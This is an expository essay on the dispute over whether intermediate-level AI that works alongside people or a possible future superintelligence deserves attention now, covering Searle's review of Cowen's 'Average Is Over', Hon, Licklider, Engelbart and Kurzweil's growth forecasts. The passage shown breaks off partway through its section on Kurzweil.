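# Intermediate-level AI or superintelligence: the dispute over what deserves attention now

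## Where the contrast comes from and what its terms mean

Rick Searle, in *2040’s America will be like 1840’s Britain, with robots?*, credited two authors with the view that people should attend to "intermediate level AI" rather than to "Kurzweil or Bostrom- like hopes and fears" about superintelligence. Intermediate-level AI is useful across much of human work but cannot yet replace human intelligence in general. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The inventor Ray Kurzweil looks forward to people merging with it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom fears that its makers would fail to control it. Both kinds of AI could matter a great deal, and the dispute is over which of them researchers, forecasters and governments should spend their limited time on now.

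Searle is an essayist in Pennsylvania who writes the blog *Utopia or Dystopia?*. The blog *Philosophical Disquisitions* (2016) interviewed him about the darker side of transhumanism (the movement to remake human beings through technology) and introduced him as a prolific commentator on all things technological. He is easy to confuse with the philosopher John Searle, who reviewed Bostrom's book at around the same time. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply to two sceptics by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refers to the philosopher.

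The essay is mostly a review of *Average Is Over*, a 2013 book by the economist Tyler Cowen, who predicts that the people who earn well will be those who work well with intelligent machines. It also returns to Adrian Hon's *A History of the Future in 100 Objects*, which Searle had already covered in *The Future As History*. Hon, a game designer trained in neuroscience, imagines small groups of people working at high speed with AI support. The phrase "intermediate level AI" is Searle's own. When he quotes Cowen, he sets the words apart and gives a page number, and he does neither for this phrase. The contrast began as a passing remark in this review, in the only sentence where Searle mentions Kurzweil and Bostrom, and he argues against neither of them.

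Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is the most likely candidate for what Searle meant, although he never names it and his essay is undated. Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, but this book, his best-known work on the subject, came out on 3 July 2014, according to Pablo and Leo, in *Superintelligence (book)*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Searle's essay had appeared by 12 January 2015, when Miller (2015), in the blog post *Our Dystopian Future?*, quoted a long passage from what he calls Searle's recent review. Searle ends the essay by promising to turn next to the new book of a woman he considers perhaps the best science writer alive, and he wrote an essay, *The Human Age*, in praise of Diane Ackerman's book of that name. Kirkus Reviews lists that book's publication date as 10 September 2014. If Ackerman is the writer he had in mind, the Cowen essay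 probably dates from the autumn of 2014 or the weeks after it, though a reviewer with an advance copy could have written it somewhat earlier. By then *Superintelligence* was well known, and Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA Series*, an online question-and-answer session, was already calling it a New York Times science bestseller.

### The terms

Searle describes a stage in which AI has made obvious gains but has not completely replaced human intelligence. He says that he is not interested in whether AI will ever replace people, and that prediction beyond a limited horizon is "a fool's game". His definition sets an upper limit on what AI can do but almost no lower one, so AI could change a great deal and still fit it. It covers a program that only plays chess, and also a system that can draft contracts, read scans and write software, as long as people are still needed for much else.

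Augmentation, which some writers call intelligence amplification, means using AI to increase what a person can do while that person stays part of the work. Automation means using AI to do a task without the person who used to do it. A supermarket barcode scanner can serve either purpose. It augments a cashier, who no longer keys in prices and can serve more customers in an hour. At the self-checkout, it helps the shop do the task without a cashier. A scanner is hardly AI, but the same distinction applies to software that drafts letters or reads X-rays. A human-AI team ordinarily means one or more people and one or more AI systems producing a joint result. Searle remarks that he almost always scans and bags his own groceries, and he reports Cowen's admission that some human-AI teams will contain no workers, only an unpaid customer.

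Economists use another pair of words for the effect on the worker. AI complements a worker if it raises the value of that person's labour, and substitutes for the worker if it lowers that value. AI that augments workers does not always complement them. Suppose the scanner lets each cashier serve 25 per cent more customers. A shop with ten cashiers and no new customers now needs only eight. The scanner augments those eight, but the other two lose their jobs. If faster service brings in enough new customers, the shop keeps all ten. So we can't tell whether a machine is good for a person's wages just from seeing that the person works faster with it. Cowen's forecast concerns wages and careers. Brookings (2013), reviewing his book, summarised it as a division of society into people whose skills complement the new machines, who win, and everyone else.

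Human-level AI, more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people across most cognitive work, though writers set the threshold in different places. In a talk on human life in a post-AGI world, Cowen said he was quite willing to accept the idea of very powerful AI but was not convinced that AGI is a well-defined concept, since he sees a continuum where others see a discrete point. If he is right, the intermediate stage has no clear end, and two people looking at the same system could disagree about whether the stage is over.

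Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The breadth of this definition excludes even the best chess program. Kurzweil uses "singularity" for a period of technological change so fast and deep that no one can now forecast what follows it, and he dates it to 2045. Other writers use the word more narrowly. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) applies it to the intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one, and he traces the basic argument to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. It helps to reserve "intelligence explosion" for this feedback process and "singularity" for the wider upheaval that Kurzweil expects from AI together with other technologies.

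### The argument in 1960

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, published half a century before Searle's essay, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) contrasted a period of joint work between people and computers with the eventual dominance of machines. By symbiosis he meant a partnership as close as that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between.

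As evidence that this would help, Licklider cited a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he needed to compare six experimental measurements of the same function, but the experimenters had all defined a key quantity differently. He spent several hours putting the figures into comparable form, after which he could read off the answer in seconds. As Licklider himself said, one researcher's record of his own work proves very little, but it does show that he expected to hand over the clerical part.

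Licklider distinguished symbiosis from a kind of system that already existed in his day, in which engineers had aimed for full automation, fallen short, and left people to do whatever the machine could not. He wrote that people in such systems are there more to help than to be helped. The attendant who comes over when a self-checkout jams has this sort of job. The attendant and the machine could loosely be called a team, but nobody would call this amplified human intelligence.

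Licklider thought it quite possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain at most of what people then considered uniquely human, and he preferred to concede the point to AI enthusiasts rather than argue about it. But he insisted that there would first be "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. A study group looking at the future needs of the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left twenty years, of which Licklider allotted five to developing the partnership and fifteen to using it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". However long the period lasted, he expected it to be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history.

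A range from 10 to 500 years is too wide to be a useful estimate. Licklider's case for building the partnership largely holds anyway, because even ten exceptionally productive years would justify five years of preparation. But the range undermines the case for leaving the aftermath alone. Somebody in 1960 who worried about machines that outthink people would have had to start work at once if the interim was going to last ten years, and could have left the problem to distant descendants if it was going to last 500. Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, reads the paper as saying that augmentation may be a passing phase on the way to full automation and yet last long enough to be worth thinking through. That is close to the position Searle ascribes to Cowen and Hon, except that it concedes that full automation may follow, while Searle takes no position on whether it will.

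Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned augmentation into a research programme with Air Force money. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) defined it as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and find solutions. He listed artefacts, language, methods and training as the four means by which people extend their native abilities. He wanted to improve the whole system that a trained person forms with their artefacts, language and methods, and the computer was only part of that system. In one of his examples, an architect designs a building on a screen three feet across with the help of a computer, the "clerk". The architect tries out layouts and makes the choices, while the computer draws the excavation into the hillside and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and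 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

Engelbart advised going after the quickest gains first and using them to reach the next ones. He proposed starting with a system that made people better at programming computers, so that better-equipped programmers could build the equipment for the next round. This feedback loop resembles the one Good described three years later, except that people remain part of it. Engelbart saw no particular reason why the gains in intellectual effectiveness should not compare with the gains in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

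In the same decade, the computer scientist John McCarthy set up a laboratory nearby at Stanford University with the other aim, building machines that could think for themselves. The journalist John Markoff later used the two laboratories to represent two philosophies of computing. The contrast is fair as history but a poor guide to present systems. The language models that people now use as assistants descend from the effort to build thinking machines, but whether a model augments or automates depends mostly on what its users do with it.

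### Three claims in one sentence

Searle's sentence combines three claims: that intermediate-level AI comes before superintelligence, that people remain valuable while it lasts, and that it therefore deserves attention first. A reader can accept any one of these and reject the other two, and the evidence bears on each differently.

Hardly anyone disputes that an intermediate stage comes before superintelligence. AI was below human level when Searle wrote, so it had to pass through such a stage unless it leapt ahead overnight. People disagree about how long the stage lasts, and the evidence consists of measured trends in what AI systems can do and forecasts based on those trends. Some defenders of the intermediate view rely on this evidence much more than others. Underwood thinks people working with AI assistance is the more coherent hopeful picture of the future, and cites the argument of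 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is unlikely to exceed human capability exponentially across a wide range of tasks. Underwood would lose that support if machines did pull far ahead, but Licklider's version would still hold, provided the interim had been long enough for people to make use of it.

Even if a machine is less capable than humans in general, people may not stay valuable. A chess engine can only play chess, yet a person sitting beside it may add nothing to its moves. People's value depends on whether, task by task, a person and the machine together do better than the machine alone, and on whether employers will pay for the difference. Three bodies of evidence bear on this: the results of freestyle chess (chess in which players may consult any program they like), experiments that compare people, AI systems and teams on the same task, and figures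 on output, pay and employment from real workplaces. Searle was far from sure that most people would do well. In a later essay, *The debate between the economists and the technologists, who wins?*, he judged that many of the economists who dismiss technological unemployment, and Markoff with them, had argued against a weak and caricatured version of the case for it.

The claim about attention is partly a judgement of value, and the "therefore" needs more support, because what happens first does not always need to be prepared for first. New parents have to buy nappies long before they pay university fees, but they may still be wise to start saving for the fees in the first year. Whether superintelligence calls for similarly early preparation depends on how likely it is, how soon it could arrive, how much is at stake, and how long the preparations would take. Chess results and wage figures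 are not enough to answer those questions.

The case for near-term attention also does not depend on people staying valuable. If intermediate-level AI pushes large numbers of them out of work, governments have more reason to watch it, and much of Searle's essay is about what Cowen's future would be like for the poor. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson arrived at similar priorities without any theory of human-AI teams. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a response to Kurzweil, he allowed that people might build superintelligent AI within a century, but thought it less likely than enthusiasts suppose and added that the possibility does not remove the need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change. His argument shows that near-term problems still deserve people's time, but not how much time, if any, distant ones should also get, or whether the two draw on the same researchers, money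 and political patience.

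## The case for watching intermediate-level AI: Cowen, Hon and Searle

In *Average Is Over*, Cowen set out to answer the question he heard most often from readers, which was what low- and mid-skilled jobs will look like in the future. He argues that as machine intelligence spreads through the economy, the gains go to whatever is still scarce. People whose skills complement the machines prosper, and the rest fall behind. This argument doesn't require machines to match human intelligence in general, which is why Searle could read the book as a case for watching the intermediate stage.

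### From smarter machines to "two nations"

Cowen sees progress coming from "an integration of capabilities" and sets aside rebellious robots and computers that fall in love. Phones, search engines, satellite navigation and better software together do work that used to need an intelligent person, whether or not anybody calls them AI. By the summer of 2011, more than half of the emails on the dating site Match.com came from matches the site had recommended. The city of Santa Cruz, California, had begun sending police officers to places where a program predicted thefts, and software from a start-up called Narrative Science could write a passable report of a sporting event. These systems were all narrow, and a person usually still acted on the result, but Cowen describes the underlying trend as machines' growing ability to substitute for intelligent human labour. He advises people to work alongside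 the machines as a way to live with that substitution.

Cowen argues, as is standard in economics, that when machines make many more things more cheaply, the benefit goes to whatever is scarce. *Average Is Over*, Farnam Street's blog post on his book, reproduces his list of what is scarce and what is not. Good land and natural resources, intellectual property (including good ideas about what to produce) and high-quality labour with unique skills are scarce. Unskilled labour is not, because more countries have joined the world economy. Nor is plain capital, meaning money in the bank or in government securities, which at the time was earning nothing or less after inflation. For example, if software could check contracts at a tenth of the old cost, every law firm would buy it and competition would drive the price down, so checking contracts would no longer earn anyone a good living. But a partner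 who can tell clients whether to do the deal at all could serve many more of them and earn more.

So Cowen asks his readers whether their skills complement the computer's, or whether the computer does better without them. His winners don't have to write code. They include people who know what kind of internet advertisement connects with viewers, or which colour of phone will sell in a given market. The Daily Beast's *Welcome to Tyler Cowen’s Future of Genius Machines* quotes him adding anyone unusually good at recruiting and directing people who are good with computers. Searle explains that marketing grows too, because sellers will have to compete for a smaller number of people with spare cash, and while computers can find these customers, it takes a person to persuade them.

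Cowen expects 10 to 15 per cent of Americans to be extremely wealthy and most of the rest to have flat or falling wages, along with plenty of "cheap fun and also cheap education". According to The Daily Beast's summary, he expects people who lose their jobs to software to move into work where employers value a trustworthy human being, such as valet, babysitter or carpenter. In the book's last paragraph, reproduced in Truthdig's *One Man’s Brave New World*, he predicts "two nations", a fantastically successful one in the dynamic sectors and another made up of everyone else.

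The evidence in his opening chapter for this last step is fairly weak. Cowen reports that young high school graduates earned 11 per cent more in 2000, after inflation, than they did over a decade later, and that the wages of young college graduates fell by more than 5 per cent. Those years include the worst recession in decades, and Cowen himself blames globalisation and the split between stagnant and dynamic sectors as well as intelligent machines. The figures fit his account, but they would look much the same if machines had contributed little.

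### How far Cowen turned away from Kurzweil

Cowen's opening chapter doesn't read as though he had considered superintelligence and rejected it, which is what Searle's contrast suggests. Cowen lists Kurzweil's work "on how humans will meld with technology" among several fascinating writings on technology and jobs, and says his own book builds on them and tries to go further in detail and breadth. New Savanna (2022), a blog with page-referenced notes on the book, concludes that Cowen neither endorses nor denies Kurzweil's claims about superintelligence. Cowen does criticise the idea that people and machines will become physically integrated. In a June 2014 review, the Future of Freedom Foundation approved of his observation that a brain needs the whole human body to work properly.

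Other reviewers drew the same contrast as Searle. The Future of Freedom Foundation reviewer, who disliked nearly everything else in the book, wrote that Cowen "wisely avoids Singularity". The reviewer at The Worthy House distinguished "strong" AI, which would have human cognition, from "weak" AI, which would not. He found Cowen's vision of weak AI working with people less ludicrous than Kurzweil's singularity, but thought Cowen offered little evidence for it beyond wishful thinking.

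The contrast with Bostrom has even less to do with the book. *Average Is Over* came out in September 2013, ten months before *Superintelligence*, so Cowen cannot have been answering it. But The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him from an interview in the magazine *The Point* as saying that he had "never been convinced" that AI would destroy the world or turn people into paper clips. The paper clips allude to a thought experiment about a machine with a badly chosen goal.

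The book sets superintelligence aside without arguing against it. As The Daily Beast observed, much of it reads as a manual for an anxious undergraduate choosing a career. A student can learn to work with software but can do very little about superintelligence, so the intermediate stage deserves most of that student's attention. This argument is good for individuals but much weaker for governments and researchers, who may also be able to do something about superintelligence.

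### Hon's hybrid world

Hon described something similar in fiction. His book is a history of the twenty-first century told through a hundred imaginary objects, and the object he dates to 2027 is the "amplified team". In a passage that Searle quotes, such teams "usually have three to seven human members" and use highly customised software to communicate faster with one another and with AI support systems. The software does some of the work and also speeds up the conversation between the people, which is often what slows a group down.

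Elsewhere in the book, people stay involved for reasons that have little to do with output. Cross Ball, which Hon dates to 2026, is a ball game played by mixed teams of humans and robots. "Bots on their own were boring; humans on their own were old-fashioned", he explains, and spectators wanted something new. In another entry from 2026, prostitutes remotely operate sophisticated dolls because the company's AI cannot yet supply the intimacy customers pay for. Searle thought this kind of remote operation might spread to nursing and psychotherapy before robots become convincing on their own.

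The book is fiction, so it isn't evidence about what will happen, but it distinguishes three reasons for keeping a person in the work. The members of an amplified team contribute skill, and they are needed only while the machine lacks it. The operator of the doll makes up for a weakness that engineers are trying to remove. The Cross Ball player is kept because the audience wants to watch people, which better robots don't change.

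Hon, like Cowen, is pessimistic about the prospects of people displaced by machines. He imagines globalisation and automation causing mass unemployment, and a religious movement in 2044 that uses drugs, targeted viruses and magnetic brain stimulation to make its converts more generous and less aggressive. Searle reads the movement as an attempt to recover the meaning that people once got from work. Cowen's equivalent is a return to strict schools that teach self-control and conscientiousness. As Searle reads him, Cowen thinks this is the only way the poor will get by.

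### When a person should defer to the machine

Cowen took his model of the human-AI team from freestyle chess, in which two low-rated amateurs with powerful hardware and several chess programs had beaten a grandmaster and his highly rated partner. In a 2013 interview quoted by Farnam Street, he said that really good players are too tempted to override the computer. He said the best teams are "epistemically modest" and run two or three programs, look for positions where the programs disagree, and spend their effort there. Farnam Street draws four lessons from the book: human-computer teams are the best teams; the person working the machine need not be an expert in the task; below some critical level of skill, adding a person makes the team less effective than the machine alone; and knowing one's limits matters more than it used to.

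A small calculation shows how the critical level works. Suppose a machine makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 right. A person reviews the decisions and may override any of them. Each override either fixes an error or introduces one, so the team's score is the machine's score plus the errors fixed minus the errors introduced.

| Case | Machine alone | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Team |
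|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge, machine at 90 | 90 | 8 | 4 | 94 |
| Poor judge, machine at 90 | 90 | 3 | 9 | 84 |
| Good judge, machine at 98 | 98 | 2 | 4 | 96 |

Both people who work with the weaker machine override it 12 times. One is right 8 times and raises the score to 94, while the other is right 3 times and lowers it to 84. In general, a person helps only if more than half of their overrides are right. When the machine improves to 98, even a person who corrects both remaining errors lowers the score to 96 if they also change 4 correct answers to wrong ones.

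The critical level therefore rises as the machine improves. The good judge catches 80 per cent of the weaker machine's errors and wrongly overrides about 4 per cent of its correct answers. If those rates stay the same, the judge stops helping once the machine gets about 95 decisions in 100 right. The poor judge catches 30 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides 10 per cent of the correct answers, so would help only a machine that got fewer than 75 right. Once the machine passes a judge's threshold, that judge's overrides make the results worse, even if the judge is as skilled as before.

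People can improve their odds of correcting a program by choosing which of its answers to check. Farnam Street quotes Cowen on the chess program Shredder, whose judgement he accepts in most situations. He expects to do best at overriding it in complex strategic positions, in some endgames, when it plays a questionable opening, and when it puts too much weight on winning material. Checking only the cases where two programs disagree also helps, because it leaves most of the correct answers alone.

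The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. If a missed error leaves a cancer untreated and wrongly overruling a correct answer leads to one unnecessary scan, a hospital may sensibly prefer the team that scores 96 to the machine that scores 98. This widens the range in which a person is worth having, but only while the machine makes serious errors that the person can catch.

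Cowen knew that the gap could close. The Daily Beast quotes his description of how computers displace people from a field. At first the machine adds almost nothing. Then experts in the field work with it to cover what it cannot do. Later, the operators need to understand the program very well but need only minimal expertise in the field. Finally, people "aren't needed much at all" because the program is so strong on its own. His advice to become a good partner for the machine therefore applies to the middle of this process, but he gives no general rule for how long the middle lasts, which is what someone choosing a forty-year career most needs to know.

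### Objections

Several readers doubted that chess was a good guide to work. The reviewer at The Worthy House pointed out that chess has clear rules and no ambiguity, and its errors always come to light, whereas most of human life calls for judgement, which he thought machines would never provide. The writer at New Savanna objected more mildly that most tasks, unlike chess, are open-ended, and that computers at the time still lagged behind six-year-olds in understanding language. He added that the over-generalisation did little damage to Cowen's overall argument.

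Language models have since weakened the part of this objection about what machines can do. Cowen's prediction that systems like Apple's Siri would improve rapidly has held up better than the reviewers' doubts. The difference between chess and work still matters, though, and it partly supports Cowen. The rules of chess define winning, but in most jobs somebody has to decide what counts as a good result, and people may keep that part of the work after machines become better at the rest.

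Searle's main complaint was political. He wished that Cowen's vision "had room for more politics" and that Cowen had said more about being poor in such a world. In Searle's account, companies would use surveillance to sell things to the rich, while debt collectors, parole officers and the police would use the same technology on the poor. He compared the result to the 1840s. He also accused Cowen of treating this outcome as settled in advance, when only political paralysis and conflict between generations stood in the way of a fairer one.

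Cowen has a partial reply. His final chapter concerns the social contract, and Blackman (2013), in *Tyler Cowen*, quotes an article drawn from the book in which he foresees "nothing short of a new political order". But he mostly treats politics as something that happens to people. He predicts that an ageing population will resist radical change and that the state will spend less on the poor, then moves on. He is entitled to predict what he would not choose, but this forecast depends on what voters and governments do, so it is shakier than his claims about technology. Brookings found a related gap in his claim that self-motivation will count for more than family background, which ignores social networks. If winners and losers live in separate communities and share few institutions, a motivated child among the losers may never meet anyone who could hire them.

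Searle also disliked the idea that people should put their faith in machines they cannot understand. He found it throughout the book, from "ugly" computer moves that baffle chess players to scientific theories too complex for any human. In a passage reproduced on the blog New Savanna, Cowen expects people to become the "handmaiden" of scientific progress rather than its driver. He also proposes that one genius machine could check another's predictions. The blog's writer asked how a cosmologist who understood neither machine could tell valid work from "high-falutin' nonsense". Searle's broader worry was that people turn to conspiracy theories and superstition when they cannot follow how decisions are made in politics, economics and science.

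A good track record can justify trusting a machine we don't understand. Most people who take a medicine don't know how it works, and rely on trials that counted how many patients recovered. Similarly, the person in the calculation above knew that the machine was right 90 times in 100. A machine can build such a record within hours in chess and within days in weather forecasting. But a sentencing decision or an economic policy may take years to show its effects, and people may never agree on whether it worked. Cowen's advice is sound where someone tracks the machine's results, but Searle is right to call it faith where no one does.

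The writer Cory Doctorow uses the term "reverse centaur" to describe a different problem. In chess, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine. A reverse centaur is a person who has to serve the machine, such as a delivery driver whose van carries software that picks the route, sets the pace and reports every lapse to a manager. The driver and the software are a human-AI team in the ordinary sense, and together they may deliver more parcels than either could alone. Licklider had already noticed people in this position in 1960. Searle reports that Cowen concedes the world may even become "dumber" as people simplify their surroundings to suit what machines can handle.

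Cowen could reply that deferring to a machine does not make anyone its servant. The freestyle player decides which programs to run, when to consult them and when to overrule them, and can quit at any time. That is true, but it shows that the difference between the player and the driver depends on who controls the work, not on how accurate the machine is. An employer who owns the software usually has that control. Cowen's own account of the future workplace gives employers a great deal of it. Brookings quotes his prediction that they will measure workers' economic value "with a sometimes oppressive precision". Evidence that a team outperforms its members therefore cannot show whether the human members have good jobs.

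### Cowen's view once the machine is smarter

By the time the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him at the Progress Conference 2024, Cowen expected AI to do far more than he had foreseen in 2013. He had abandoned a set of difficult economics questions because OpenAI's o1 model answered them too easily. He said he would not be shocked if a model regularly beat human experts in less than three years. He compared himself to the chess champion Garry Kasparov during his first match against the computer Deep Blue. Kasparov won that match but lost the second.

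Yet Cowen thought that AI would add only about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He reasoned that when one input becomes plentiful, the others hold production back. Much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce. A drug that would have taken twenty years to develop might take ten, but it would still need clinical trials and regulatory approval. By his rough count, government, healthcare, education and non-profit organisations make up about half of the US economy, and he thought they would take about thirty years to adapt or be replaced. In Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*, an interview with Joel Hellermark, he put the slow-moving share of the economy at 40 to 50 per cent and named coding as an important exception.

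Slow sectors alone cannot explain a figure as low as half a point. If half of the economy grew by 20 per cent in a year and the other half stood still, the whole economy would grow by 10 per cent. Cowen can answer that the fast half would soon make up a smaller share of the economy. As its products got cheaper, people would spend more on care, schooling and other services that had not become cheaper to provide, which economists call cost disease. He also expects energy shortages and fierce opposition from people who do not want their world to change. These are sensible reasons to expect growth well below 20 per cent, but none of them leads to a particular number, and half a point is best read as his personal judgement. It is also less dramatic than he made it sound, since over 30 to 40 years it would leave the economy about 16 to 22 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

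Patel pressed Cowen on whether AI is just one input among several. If AI can do a worker's job, he argued, then every barbershop could have a thousand times as many workers, and labour would stop being a bottleneck. Cowen replied that other constraints would then bind more tightly. He said that all inputs other than AI would rise in marginal value and that he was such an input himself, "or I hope". This is a fair answer about growth, but it leaves open what happens to wages, because scarcity would raise human workers' pay only if they could still supply something scarce.

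On 24 February 2026, Cowen told the economist Russ Roberts on EconTalk (2026) that he had already changed how he spends at least half of his working time in response to AI. He was making more podcasts because AI competed with them less than with his writing, and giving more talks in person because AI cannot do that at all. He had also told his students to learn one of the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo's models from an AI system, after which he would teach it himself and leave them to compare the two privately. He expected to lose more of his current advantages over time.

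Cowen also thought that leading models give better answers about governance, on average, than most of the people in office. He said the difficulty was whether people would listen. This repeats the advice about Shredder, but governance has no agreed score. Roberts objected that governing almost always involves trade-offs, so there is nothing to optimise. Cowen answered that AI would serve as an aid, and that he would still vote for an AI over most current leaders.

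Cowen firmly rejected the idea of mass unemployment. He expected new jobs in energy, in testing the drugs and devices that AI helps to invent, and in government law, because somebody will have to write laws for AI. A large part of him believed that AI would draft those laws better, but he did not think people would let it. Lawyers would keep this work because society allows only humans to make law. Their position resembles that of Hon's Cross Ball players, who do not have to outperform the robots to keep their place in the game.

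The scarcity step of the 2013 argument still holds, since it never depended on people being smarter than machines, but what is scarce has changed. In 2013 Cowen heavily emphasized analytical ability. Now he says that extra intelligence loses value as machines supply more of it. He told Patel that he saw his role shifting from producing content toward connecting people. The advice to work well with machines also still holds, at least for now. On EconTalk he proposed spending a third of college teaching time on using AI, although he expected people to learn quickly how to write good prompts and to need that skill less and less.

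His account of who loses has changed more. In 2013, graduates who went into law, finance and consulting were doing well because those fields reward general intelligence. In 2026 he thought it possible that upper-middle-class professionals would be displaced most, and that consulting firms could do much of their work with a third of their staff. He imagined a partner on $1.4 million a year moving to Houston to earn $300,000 at an energy company. Few people would call that hardship, but he worried about how such an influential group would vote. He now names worse governance as his biggest worry, with or without AI, and says that economists have far better models of markets than of politics. He is now much closer to Searle's complaint, though he worries more about angry professionals making politics worse than about how political decisions will affect the poor.

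The part of the case that holds up least well is the role it gives to a person who improves the machine's answers by correcting them. As the calculation showed, that role shrinks as the machine makes fewer errors, which Cowen had predicted. On his later view, the intermediate stage may still last for decades, because it now depends on how slowly hospitals, universities and governments change, whereas Searle had defined it by what AI could not yet do. Cowen told Patel that he trusts AI experts about AI and experts on the diffusion of technology about how fast it spreads. Anyone who trusts both groups in this way has to accept that a machine could be well beyond human experts while most of the economy is still learning to use it. Slow adoption would give workers time to adjust, but it would not make such a machine easier to control.

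## Kurzweil's forecast of a merger between people and machines

Cowen expects hospitals, regulators and energy shortages to hold back much of what AI makes possible, whereas Ray Kurzweil based his forecast on a technological trend that, he says, continued straight through two world wars and the Great Depression. He began studying the trend for business reasons. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls realising in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. So he gathered data on how fast electronics, memory and communications were improving, and tried to design for the technology that would exist when he finished. He later used the same method to forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

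### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolution, in both living things and technology, speeds up because each stage uses the products of the last to create the next. His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

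Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last part of this chart. Before chips, engineers built computers from electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Kurzweil calls each of these a paradigm and says each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. When engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller and cheaper, they had a strong reason to develop transistors, and growth continued. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

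He also offers a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge (V = aW) and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power (dW/dt = bV). Together these give dW/dt = abW, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises. The curve he fitted to his data has this faster shape:

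log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

It implies a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2045.

This model's result depends mostly on the assumption that a computer's power is proportional to knowledge. If doubling that power instead took four times as much knowledge, because the easy improvements come first, the same feedback loop would produce linear growth under constant spending. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative, since independent innovations multiply one another's effects, but only data can show whether it is correct. Even a curve that fits past data may not explain it. Luu (2022), in *futurist predictions*, complains that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored the mechanism. According to Luu, semiconductor engineers widely expected when Kurzweil was writing that faster-than-exponential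 gains would not last and that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

The evidence is much weaker when Kurzweil extends the law to technological change as a whole, whose pace he says doubles every decade. He supports this with fifteen lists of milestones, running from the origin of life to modern technology, in which the gaps between events keep shrinking. But modern authors compiled all fifteen lists, and people know more about the recent past and divide it more finely, which would shrink the gaps even if progress were steady.

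His claim that 25 calendar years will bring a century of progress at today's rate is also generous. You can get that figure by crediting each decade with the pace it reaches only at its end, so that ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times give 20 + 40 + 40 years of progress. If the pace rises smoothly, doubling every decade, 25 years bring only about 67 years' worth.

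### From computing power to intelligence

A small change in doubling time makes a large difference to growth over decades. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a millionfold in twenty years, while one that doubles every two years grows only about a thousandfold. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil said that the computer in a mobile phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful than the IBM computer he had shared with other students at MIT, which is a billionfold gain in computing power per dollar. He expected another billionfold gain within 25 years. Each such gain takes about thirty doublings. The first thirty had taken roughly forty years, or about sixteen months each, and the next thirty would have to take about ten months each.

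Kurzweil estimated the human brain's speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected a supercomputer to reach this speed by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2023, though he gave about 2020 in another passage of the same essay. The brain estimate is rough, but if computing power doubles every year, a true figure a hundred times higher would delay these dates by less than seven years.

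Kurzweil himself calls the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for intelligence. His forecast also depends on somebody finding the software of intelligence at about the time the hardware becomes cheap. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) illustrates why faster hardware isn't enough with an example adapted from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge: a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

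Kurzweil saw two main routes to the software and preferred copying the design of the human brain. By 2005 he thought the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and he expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He also expected engineers to train large neural networks, perhaps combined with other methods, to understand written language. He thought such systems would read on their own by the 2010s and could then work through all the world's literature. He expected either route to lead to computers that passed the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that a judge could not tell their conversation from a person's.

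The second route is much like the way developers later built language models, without a detailed map of the brain. This counts in Kurzweil's favour, since his date may hold even though the method he thought most promising did not succeed. But his charts don't support the extra premise for either route. Scanners can collect twice as much data every year without scientists understanding twice as much, and the price of a calculation doesn't indicate how many calculations it takes to train an intelligent system.

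Kurzweil expects machines to surpass people soon after reaching human level, because machines can copy what they learn. His team spent years training one research computer to recognise continuous speech, and any other computer could then load the result in seconds, whereas a person learning French has to start from the beginning.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 marks the point when, by his estimate, the machine intelligence created each year would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. The order of magnitude follows from his price forecasts. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of every human brain on Earth by about 2049, and at that price a trillion dollars would buy a billion times as much. But the arithmetic doesn't show that society would break with its past when machine intelligence is a billion times as powerful rather than a thousand times. With yearly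 doubling, the lower threshold would be reached twenty years sooner.
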